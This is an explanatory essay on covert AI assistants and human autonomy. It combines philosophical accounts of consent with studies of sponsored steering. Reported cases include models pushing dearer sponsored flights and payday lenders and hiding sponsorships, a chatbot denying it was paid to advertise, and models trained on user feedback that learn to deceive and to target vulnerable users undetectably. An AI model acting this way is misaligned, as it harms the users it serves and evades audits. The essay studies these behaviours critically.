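# Covert AI Assistants: Deception, Persuasion, Coercion and Human Agency

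## AI assistants, covert influence and the conditions of agency

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as answering a question, recommending a product, drafting a letter or booking a table. Users generally assume that it works for them. A covert assistant secretly departs from this assumption by passing for a human, pursuing a goal the user does not know about, or steering the user's choices by means the user cannot see. Philosophers have long debated what a decision needs to count as a person's own, mostly with patients and citizens in mind rather than software users. We can use their answers to identify what a covert assistant takes away from its user, and to distinguish the effects of a lie, a fee and a well-placed suggestion.

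### From voice assistants to agents

Early voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa could do little outside a fixed set of tasks. They matched a spoken request to a known intention and read the answer aloud, and many systems of that generation used templates and handwritten rules to word their answers. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) contrast these with assistants built on foundation models, which learn from very broad data, such as the text of the internet, and serve many purposes after further training. The newer assistants can hold an open-ended conversation, break a goal into steps and use outside tools. By 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released agents that can operate a web browser, as *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) notes. The assistants of 2026 also carry out the steps needed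 to reach a result the user specifies.

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. In their example of making a dinner reservation, the assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers some choices and submits the restaurant's form. By "agent" they mean any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal with some independence, whether or not it has beliefs or desires.

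The definition depends on what the designers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. The definition also includes no moral test. Covert assistants are still hard to fit within it. Suppose that designers build a program to sell one hotel chain's rooms while it appears to give impartial advice. Its function then includes something the user does not expect. It seems best to call it an assistant anyway, because the user treats it as one, and to locate the fault in the mismatch between its presented role and its actual one.

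Gabriel and colleagues also want assistants to avoid surprising their users, and to check in before taking a step the user might not foresee. This is good advice for steps the user can see. But a user who never learns why a certain hotel was listed first will not be surprised by it, so a lack of surprise does not show whether the assistant served the user well or covertly steered them.

### What an assistant can hide

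An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Users ordinarily assume they are the principal. An assistant that acts for someone else is not covert if everyone knows this, as with a shop's customer-service assistant. An assistant operates covertly when it hides from the user that it is an AI, what its aims are, or how it influences them.

An AI assistant hides its identity if it joins a chat under a human name and lets the user believe it is a person. It hides its aim if it pursues an undisclosed goal that the user would want to know about, such as earning a commission on bookings. It hides its method if the user sees the advice but cannot tell why it came in that order, in that tone or at that moment. Any of these can occur alone. An assistant openly identified as a program may have a concealed sponsor, and a company may disclose a sponsorship without showing how it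 affects the rankings.

Donath (2018) warned about assistants with hidden aims before the technology could do very much. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* compares Alexa with AIBO, a robot dog that Sony discontinued in 2006. AIBO was designed to seem sentient, and it paused before some responses as though thinking them over. Owners grew so attached that in 2015 a Japanese temple held a funeral for nineteen AIBOs that no longer worked. Donath grants that this was manipulation of a sort but finds it innocent, because AIBO was not used to sell them anything or pry out their secrets. An AIBO also belonged entirely to its buyer, while "Alexa has customers", Donath writes, rather than an owner in the household. Amazon's speaker connected its buyer to a program on Amazon's computers, which added each request to a record of past searches and purchases and took orders for Amazon's goods.

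Donath's worry is about trust. A calm manner and a direct gaze are reasonable evidence about a person because they have some connection with what the person thinks and feels, but in a machine the designer selects them. A robot that asks about feelings as part of a therapy programme can look and sound just like one that collects weaknesses for a marketing system. Donath expected household robots to follow newspapers and websites into advertising and to be better at it, since people give more weight to a message from a trusted companion than to an ordinary advertisement. This forecast rested on the history of media businesses and a handful of studies of persuasive robots, and nobody had yet observed a covert assistant influencing its users. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future in November 2023 extends the forecast to assistants that whisper prompts into the user's ear during conversations.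 An employer might supply one that encourages long hours and discourages joining a union, and users who repeat its lines to other people would become agents of its sponsor.

### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, for one's own reasons. Autonomy is more demanding, since people have it only to the extent that their own values and decisions govern their lives. If an assistant tricks a traveller who wants a quiet room into believing that a good hotel is noisy, and the traveller books elsewhere for that reason, the traveller still acts as an agent but with less autonomy, because deception produced the belief behind the choice.

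The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* draws a related distinction between freedom and autonomy. Freedom is the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires themselves are independent and authentic. The entry adds that autonomy can describe a whole person or just one range of acts. Covert assistants mostly operate at the smaller scale, distorting a choice of hotels or savings accounts without affecting the rest of a person's life. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) also focus on this scale and accept that some local losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with help may have little to regret.

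### Five conditions and where they come from

Much of the thinking about what an autonomous decision requires comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) name three conditions of autonomous action: intention, understanding and noncontrol, meaning the absence of control by others. They require only substantial understanding and noncontrol, because requiring both to be complete would make genuine consent unattainable for real patients.

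The book's eighth chapter, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, adds the idea of authorisation, which means giving another person the authority to act and taking responsibility for what follows. A patient who gives in to a doctor's orders has assented, but has not authorised anything. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the phrase "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they mention that someone might want to extend it to everyday acts such as hiring an agent. It might also apply to using an assistant. A user who tells an assistant to book a hotel gives it authority and accepts responsibility for the bill. If the assistant is actually working for the hotel, it is not doing what the user authorised.

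The same chapter treats competence as a separate matter. Competence is the ability to perform a task, so a person is competent or incompetent only in relation to a particular task. Someone may be able to weigh a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or be able to do so today but not next month. Ability varies by degrees, but institutions set a threshold because they have to decide whom to ask for consent. Competence belongs to persons, whereas understanding and noncontrol belong to particular acts. A competent adult can therefore fall short of autonomy in a single booking, and people who deal with a covert assistant are usually in this situation.

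Buijsman and colleagues treat metacognition, a person's sense of how well their own thinking is going, as part of competence, which makes competence easier to undermine. People can see when a shovel is damaged, but AI systems seldom give any comparable sign that an output is unreliable, so users cannot tell when to stop relying on it and start checking. Buijsman and colleagues are discussing unintended failures, and covert steering would make the problem worse because its designers have a reason to hide such signs.

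The political philosopher Joseph Raz approached autonomy by asking what a society should promote. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises the conditions for autonomy in his book *The Morality of Freedom* as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency for the purposes of AI policy. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are not the product of outside manipulation or distortion. Agency, a term Prunkl uses more narrowly than most writers, means being able to act on those beliefs and values, with meaningful options to choose from.

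Between them these writers supply five conditions, though no one of them lists all five in this form.

| Condition | What it requires | Faden and Beauchamp | Raz | Prunkl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person can reason, decide and carry out the decision | A mark of autonomous persons, not of single acts | Appropriate mental abilities | Part of agency |
| Understanding | The person grasps the facts that matter to the decision | A condition of autonomous action | Not listed separately | Part of authenticity |
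| Adequate options | The person has a reasonable range of acceptable choices | Not listed separately | An adequate range of options | Part of agency |
| Independence | Nobody else controls the decision | Noncontrol | Independence | Divided between the two: manipulation under authenticity, paternalism under agency |
| Authenticity | The values behind the decision are the person's own | Not required | Not listed separately | One of the two dimensions |

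The table has no row for intention because intention is part of agency itself. Covert assistants rarely interfere with it, since they depend on users intentionally clicking, paying and signing.

### Where the accounts disagree

Bioethicists and theoretical philosophers disagree about authenticity. Many bioethicists consider it too stringent for practical use, according to *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (2018), which names Faden and Beauchamp among those who omit it and argues for restoring it. Ahlin Marceta (2018), in *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, describes a conception that Beauchamp proposed with James Childress, on which the everyday choices of generally competent people are autonomous so far as they are intentional, informed and free of controlling influences. A hospital can apply this conception when it must decide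 promptly whether to respect a refusal and cannot first investigate where the patient's values came from. An assistant, though, may talk with the same person every day for years. If it slowly changed what the person cared about, each later choice could be intentional, well informed and free of pressure at the moment of choosing, and only a condition of authenticity would reveal the change. Philosophers have rival theories of authenticity. Prunkl favours one from John Christman, on which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection, and infers that watching behaviour cannot settle whether a system manipulates its users.

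The Stanford Encyclopedia's distinction would make a shortage of options a lack of freedom, while Raz treats it as a defect of autonomy. Philosophers also disagree about how many options are enough. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, rejects adequacy as the standard and argues for optimality, adding against Raz that some people's options may be inadequate unless they include morally bad ones. The choice of standard matters when an assistant quietly drops one hotel from a list of three hundred. The remaining 299 are clearly an adequate range, but by a standard of optimality the user might have lost something, if that standard applies to choices this small, which is far from clear.

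Deception causes the sharpest disagreement. Faden and Beauchamp hold that an action based on false beliefs about relevant matters is less than fully autonomous. Taylor (2024) denies this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. Taylor begins with a patient who refuses any drug that has sexual side effects. The physician prescribes such a drug for high blood pressure and falsely says it has no such effects. The patient does not seem to have taken the drug autonomously, and there are two possible explanations. Either the false belief itself undermined the patient's autonomy, or the physician undermined it by shaping the patient's beliefs to get the decision the physician wanted.

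Taylor uses a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to separate the explanations. Candace asks Courtney, who is unwilling to store the property of dictators, to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. In one version Candace knows the history of the skis and keeps quiet, and in the other neither of them knows it. Taylor argues that Courtney's autonomy is intact in the second version because nobody else is directing her, even though her state of mind is identical in both, which seems to show that ignorance is what counts. Her consent may still fail, since on Taylor's view consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. Taylor also presents an opposing argument from Sarah Buss, that people who authorise an act under a mistaken description have, in an obvious sense, not authorised what they are doing.

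An assistant can misreport how noisy a hotel is by accident or for a commission, and the user ends up with the same false belief. Faden and Beauchamp's view implies that the user loses autonomy in both cases, while Taylor's implies this only when the assistant does it for a commission. Taylor's view fits the fact that people resent a hidden sponsor more than a mistake. But Buss's argument seems hard to escape for a user who ends up in the wrong hotel, whatever the reason. When a covert assistant lies, the user has a false belief and is also under someone's control, so Taylor's view and Faden and Beauchamp's both imply a loss of autonomy. Their disagreement matters more when an assistant says only true things but selects them to suit a hidden principal, because the user might understand every fact on the screen and still be under someone's control.

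### Software that earns from what users do

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) models how the steering works. It considers programs that have a model of their environment, act on it to reach a goal and learn from the results. It focuses on the case where the environment is a person and the program's reward depends on what that person does. For example, a video site may earn from clicks and a shop from purchases. The program chooses what to show, the user responds, the response provides both a reward and information about the user, and the cycle repeats.

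They describe the user with the standard formula of decision theory. A person in situation *s* considers each available action *a* and computes its expected utility, which is the worth of each possible outcome *s′* multiplied by its probability and then added up:

$$EU(a, s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, U(a, s')$$

The person then takes the action with the highest total. Nobody does this in full, because people have limited time, information and memory. They use heuristics instead, which are shortcuts that work well in familiar settings and badly in others. The formula is useful because an outside party can influence each of its parts separately.

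In this scheme, coercion changes the actions available to the user. The program blocks an action or attaches a condition to it. Burr and colleagues give the mild example of a promotional video that the user cannot skip, though philosophers dispute whether something so slight counts as coercion. Deception changes what the user expects an action to bring. The user reasons correctly from false premises, as when someone clicks on a misleading headline and finds nothing of interest.

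Burr and colleagues class everything else as persuasion and single out two forms, trading and nudging. In trading, the program offers something that it predicts will benefit both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click or a discount in return for a sale. It takes the user's interests into account only as a means to its own reward. In nudging, the program leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged and works through the user's heuristics, for example through the order of a list or a pre-ticked option. A nudge may help or harm the user. On their definition, it is not deception as long as the program does not misrepresent the options.

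Rational persuasion fits this classification awkwardly. An assistant that changes a user's mind with a true and relevant fact alters the probabilities in the formula, just as a deceptive one does. The formula doesn't include whether the user's new belief is true, or whether the user knows who is paying. The model is also dated in one respect, because Burr and colleagues assumed that people could not converse with such software and that it had to infer their wishes from clicks. Users can now converse with it, so a program can make a false statement to one person about a particular hotel just as that person is deciding.

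The designers choose what the program is rewarded for, but it can learn its tactics by trial and error without the designers planning them. Burr and colleagues point out that the program cannot distinguish a user's preferences from their weaknesses by behaviour alone.

### An invented example: two hotels

In a hypothetical example, a traveller asks an assistant to find a hotel. Hotel A is worth 100 to the traveller if it is quiet and 30 if it is noisy. The true chance of noise is 10%, so the hotel's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93. Hotel B is worth 70 for certain, and it pays the assistant's principal a commission the traveller doesn't know about. With accurate information and no interference, the traveller books A.

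Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that the chance of noise is 60%. If the traveller believes it, A seems to be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58, and B looks better. The traveller then chooses sensibly on a false premise and gives up 23 units of expected value. The condition of understanding has failed and, on Taylor's account, so has independence.

Hiding the commission makes the lie more likely to work. The traveller values A below B only if they put the chance of noise above three in seven, or about 43%. Starting from the true figure of 10%, they would have to move roughly two thirds of the way towards the assistant's 60%. A traveller who thought the assistant was impartial might well accept the 60% figure in full. One who knew about the commission and moved only halfway would estimate the risk at 35%, value A at 75.5 and still book it.

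If the assistant instead tells the truth about the noise but adds a fee of 30 to A, A drops to 63 and the traveller again takes B, this time with every belief correct. This is coercion in Burr and colleagues' sense, because the fee makes an option worse. A discount on B can produce the same preference. B leads by 2 whether A carries a fee of 25 (70 to 68) or B carries a discount worth 25 (95 to 93). But the discount gives the traveller 95, which is more than the original 93, while the fee gives the traveller 70. The two would be equivalent under a theory based only on which hotel ranks higher, so any account of coercion has to depend heavily on the starting point from which gains and losses are measured.

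The assistant may also list B first, without lying or charging extra for A. Suppose travellers look past the first entry only 40% of the time, and choose A whenever they do. On average they end up with 0.4 × 93 + 0.6 × 70 = 79.2. Nobody believes anything false about either hotel, and both remain available at the usual price. The assistant has used travellers' habit of stopping early, which affects their independence and may also reduce their competence in practice. The average loss of 13.8 is smaller than the lie's 23, but it depends on how often travellers stop early. If only one in ten looked further, the average would be 72.3, just 2.3 more than with the lie.

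The principal earns nothing from honest advice, a commission on 60% of bookings from listing B first, and a commission on all bookings from either the fee or, if every traveller believes it, the lie. A program that learned from commissions alone would have an incentive to use the lie or the fee unless complaints or detection carried a penalty.

Authenticity is not at issue in a single booking, because the value the traveller places on each hotel does not change. It would be at issue if a year of such recommendations led the traveller to value places like B at 95. Burr and colleagues call such changes second-order effects, in which prolonged use alters the beliefs and utilities that a person brings to every later choice.

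Burr and colleagues describe a user who looks at options and picks one. A traveller who asks a 2026-style agent to find and book somewhere quiet may never see a list. If the agent books B, the traveller has looked past the first entry 0% of the time and gets 70.

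## How assistants come to have hidden aims

In the hotel example, the assistant pursued a commission from the outset. Real assistants run on large language models, the foundation models that produce text, and such a model does not favor any hotel when its developer releases it. An assistant can come to have a hidden aim in three main ways. A provider or a paying advertiser can write the aim into the assistant's instructions. An outsider can introduce it through the web pages, tool results or saved notes that the assistant relies on. Training can also produce it, when developers reward clicks or approval as a stand-in for the user's good.

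The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "double agents" for assistants that secretly work for someone other than their user. The term fits when an outside party has paid for the assistant's instructions. But an assistant that repeats a clinic's sales pitch may be doing its best to follow its user's request, and one that has learned to flatter may not serve any outside party.

### Instructions the user cannot see

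A company that builds a service on a language model usually puts a block of text, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. The model processes both, but the user sees only their own messages and the replies. A system prompt can set the tone, rule out certain topics or name the company's sponsors.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models behave when the system prompt creates a conflict of interest. In the main experiment, the model acted as a booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines and had two flights to offer, with the sponsored one nearly twice as expensive. The user's message hinted at a job and circumstances that made the user seem either well off or poor. The model reasoned in writing before answering in some runs and answered directly in others. Wu and colleagues also tested situations in which the user had already chosen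 a flight, wanted help with a maths problem, or was in financial trouble.

| Situation | What the assistant might do | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a flight | Recommend the dearer, sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 83% |
| The user asks to book an unsponsored flight | Interrupt with the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 up to 94% |
| Same, after interrupting | Describe the sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
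| Same, after interrupting | Leave out the price | 21% on average, Qwen 3 Next 24%, GPT-3.5 92% |
| Same, after interrupting | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The user asks for help with a maths problem | Solve it, but also promote a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The user is short of money and asks for advice | Suggest a sponsoring payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus 0–1%, every other model tested above 60% |

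Most models recommended the more expensive flight less often to users who seemed poor. Eight of the 23 still recommended it to them more than half the time, and only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) did so less than 30% of the time. Written reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for well-off users by 17.5 percentage points on average, while the 9-point fall for poor users was within the margin of error. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in GPT, but favoured the sponsor more in Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

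Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission separately. They model the probability that the assistant recommends the sponsored flight as

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other one, *w* is the user's wealth, and *r* is the share of the price that the site keeps. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term α captures a model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, β the weight it gives to the user's costs, and γ the weight it gives to the company's income. Dividing by wealth makes the same price gap count for more when the user has less: $750 is one and a half times the wealth of someone with $500, but less than half a percent of $200,000.

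Almost all the models favoured the sponsored flight at a moderate to high rate. Most also responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission, so they were not maximising anybody's revenue. A program that had learned from commissions, like the one Burr and colleagues describe, would presumably push harder for a larger commission. The mention of a sponsor was enough to make these models favour its flight, though most did so less when the user could not afford it. Even when the user had just enough for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one in 21.4% of trials on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 82.3%.

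A site can instruct the model in its system prompt to put customers first. This helped with most models, though not always enough. It backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's cost, duration or stopovers. The assistants steered users through what they mentioned, praised and left out. Claude 4.5 Opus refused to promote payday lenders and rarely talked up the sponsored flight, but when it did mention that flight, it failed at least 95% of the time to say that the airline was a sponsor. A model can apparently treat users decently in other ways without telling them who is paying.

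These simulations use invented customers, and one flight is worse than the other only because it costs more. They measure how readily models go along with a sponsor, not how often companies write such prompts.

### Newer models, and a defence that works

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten models whose weights anyone can download, including two that the Chinese developer Qwen released in February and April 2026. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative cost $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to well-off users, as in the original study, where the rates were 64.1% for well-off users and 48.6% for other users. The open models promoted payday lenders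 to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

The user's wealth again mattered far more than the site's commission. On GPT-3.5, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because both studies used a language model to classify the replies. Maier and colleagues found that their headline figure depended on which model they used as the judge. When three judges classified the same thousand replies, one counted 47% as sponsored, another 65% and the third 71%. An early version of their test also suggested that the assistants concealed sponsorship only 3% of the time. The judge had been reading the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure,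 although the user would never have seen it. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves because they held up under all three judges.

Maier and colleagues also tested a defence for users. They added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% on the open models and to zero on the OpenAI models. By comparison, a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

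This is encouraging, but in the added sentence the user both requests a table and tells the assistant how to decide. A user who says they want the cheapest flight leaves little room for anyone to steer the choice. People often turn to an assistant because they don't yet know what to ask for. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that someone in financial distress who takes the first loan on offer is in no position to request a comparison.

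### Material the assistant relies on

Outsiders without access to the system prompt can still influence an assistant's answers by influencing what it reads before it responds, such as web search results and the output of other companies' tools. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which are all conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information that private medical providers were promoting. A clinic can benefit this way without any arrangement with the chatbot's maker.

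The best measurement of how promotional material changes advice comes from an experiment by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that physicians wrote 33 clinical cases and that twelve models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Nothing else changed, so any difference in treatment choice came from the advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to always being chosen.

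*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the experiment, reports that the advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. Wu and colleagues' models, by contrast, had a sponsor's wishes in their instructions. According to the summary, the three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect, so a developer can apparently build a model that reads an advertisement without being swayed by it.

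The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among clinically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring for patients' health, but it makes the influence very hard to spot, because a doctor who checked the answer against clinical guidance would find nothing wrong. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers, and the models' expressed confidence did not change. The researchers did not examine whether this altered prescriptions, and their test put a single advertisement into a single question, which may not resemble how companies will show advertisements in practice.

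Assistants also respond to cruder cues than a sales pitch. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2025) gave models a task from earlier research on human decision making, in which participants must decide how to make a choice before making it. They added standard nudges, such as labelling one option as the default or offering a suggestion before or after the choice. People respond to these nudges too, but Cherep and colleagues found that the models responded to excess.

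Leaving a booking to an agent may not protect a traveller from pre-ticked boxes and flattering layouts. If the agent gives even more weight to a default than a person would, a hotel can gain by marking its most expensive room as the default, and the traveller never sees the page on which it did so. Sellers have noticed that agents now act as buyers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver advertising to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools.

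An assistant's memory can make the influence last. Many assistants keep notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. If a line favouring one company gets into those notes, the assistant may treat it as the user's own preference months later, when neither the user nor the provider could easily trace its source.

Assistants may also favour the company that made them. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, collects evidence from outside medicine. In one audit, seven code-writing models systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. In another, models ranked AI products from their own maker about 0.2 places higher than the products' test results justified. This effect is small, and such a preference doesn't prove that anybody ordered it, since a model could pick it up from its training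 text. The review found two relevant studies in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

### Aims learned from clicks and approval

Developers cannot directly measure whether an assistant has benefited its user, so they measure something that usually accompanies that benefit, such as a click, a return visit or a thumbs-up, and train the model to get more of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers, the developers fit a reward function that predicts the ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers with a high predicted rating. This causes problems when the ratings do not reflect what is good for the user. Ratings are a kind of behaviour, so Burr and colleagues' warning about mistaking weaknesses for preferences applies to them too.

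*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how training on human ratings could produce manipulation. An authoritative tone can lead raters to approve a wrong answer, and training then reinforces both the tone and the error. The paper also describes how a model could imitate the manipulative talk in novels and other internet text, which is plentiful and often too subtle to filter out easily. A system may also behave perfectly in the situations it trained on but pursue a different goal in unfamiliar ones, in which case the developers' tests would not reveal the aim.

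In 2023, the idea that training on user feedback could teach assistants to manipulate users was largely conjecture. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it by training language models on feedback from simulated users in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win positive feedback. In runs where only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

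Some invented numbers show why so small a group is enough. Suppose that an honest answer earns approval from 80% of users of every kind. A manipulative answer earns approval from 95% of vulnerable users, but puts off the others, of whom only 30% approve. A model that manipulates everyone gets

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.30 = 0.313$$

which is far below the 0.80 for honesty, so training would soon discourage it. A model that can tell the groups apart, and manipulates only the vulnerable users, gets

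$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.80 = 0.803$$

The model gains only three more approvals per thousand conversations than it would by being honest, but training reinforces any detectable improvement, and the reward doesn't penalize this one. The behavior would also be hard to find in an audit, because an auditor who read fifty conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users, and would then find nothing wrong.

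Williams and Carroll discuss two measures that may seem promising, though they don't present either as a solution. One is to add more safety training, and the other is to have a second model screen out bad answers during training. Their experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a vulnerability in its users. Because they built that vulnerability into simulated users, the experiment doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect with real people.

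Unusually, nobody chose this kind of aim. No advertiser paid for it, and the developers may have been trying to make people happy. Taylor's account depends on somebody else directing the decision, so it doesn't clearly imply that anybody has controlled the user. Still, the case seems closer to control than to an honest mistake, because the program selects a statement for its effect on this particular user and would have given a less susceptible user a different one.

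### Whether users notice

Hidden aims would matter less if people could spot them. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that puts advertisements in its answers and watched people use it, in a study titled *GenAI Advertising* and later published as *Ads That Talk Back*. For each conversation, the system identified a topic, inferred a profile of the user from the chat, and picked one of ten products at random to imitate an advertising auction. It then instructed the model to mention the product in its reply where relevant.

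The 179 participants, all in the United States, believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They completed three set tasks, such as writing a story, making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then one task of their own, and then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. Tang and colleagues divided them among three versions of the chatbot: one without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, and one with advertisements marked by a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups of about thirty.

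Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant took the online-course company Coursera and the professional network LinkedIn for popular, trustworthy sources. Others mistook the advertising links for references. Of the six chatbots, GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements scored highest for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, ahead of the same model with no advertisements. The groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that hidden advertising made the experience worse.

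About half of the people shown the label said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it, though it did lower trust in the chatbot overall. Many participants preferred to raise the matter in conversation, and about eighteen asked the chatbot about the advertising. Asking was not a reliable way to find out, since the chatbot said no when one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

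Another participant found that the chatbot had mentioned the design company Canva in a cover letter, as a tool the applicant supposedly used to make classroom materials. An applicant who sent such a letter without reading it closely would be giving an employer an advertisement and a possibly false claim about themselves.

Standard tests of ability would not have revealed the advertising either. On six sets of reading, mathematics, coding and science questions, the model with advertising instructions scored within about 3 percentage points of the same model without them, and it did slightly better on two sets. It did score lower on a separate test in which another model judged the quality of conversations.

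Tang and colleagues showed advertisements at every relevant opportunity, nearly eight times per conversation on average. An advertiser who wanted to stay hidden would use fewer. The study measured people's opinions of products rather than their purchases. In their 2026 essay *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

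### Labelled advertisements and hidden steering

Companies already sell advertising openly in AI assistants. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that the search company Perplexity began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, followed a few months later by Microsoft's Copilot, and then by Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertisements and AI "unsettling", but the company began a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks the trial was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

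According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should remain distinct from the assistant's answers and should not influence them. The paper also reports that US senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

The two companies' statement promises to keep advertisements distinct from answers and to keep them from influencing answers. Users can check the first promise much more easily, because they can see whether a box below an answer is marked "Sponsored", although Tang and colleagues' study shows that people may overlook the label. The second promise depends on what the model processes before it writes. If the provider adds the advertisement after the model has finished, it cannot affect that answer. If the model processes the advertisement's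 text before writing, the Mount Sinai experiment suggests that many models will favour the product. The advertisements in that experiment were all clearly labelled in the text the model received, but most of the answers did not pass this information on to users.

None of these studies shows a major provider secretly taking payment to change its answers. Some ChatGPT users believe they have seen paid placements in its replies, but a suspicious recommendation is weak evidence of this. A model may name a famous brand simply because the brand appeared in its training text. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend that developers and health systems put the same question to an assistant with and without the promotional material and compare the results. A provider can do this thousands of times before it releases a product, and an outside auditor could do it with the provider's cooperation. A user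 cannot make the comparison because they have no answer produced without the promotional material.

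## Deception and what the user understands

Deception is influence that works by causing or sustaining a false belief, and a false belief that a user picks up from an assistant may well last. Among people, deception normally involves someone who knows the truth and means to hide it. Researchers disagree about whether a language model knows or means anything, and so about how much of the human idea applies to machines.

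### Defining deception for a machine

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) takes the traditional definition of lying from the philosopher James Edwin Mahon. On this definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in order to make the listener believe it. If AI systems have neither beliefs nor intentions, they cannot lie in this sense, even when they mislead users.

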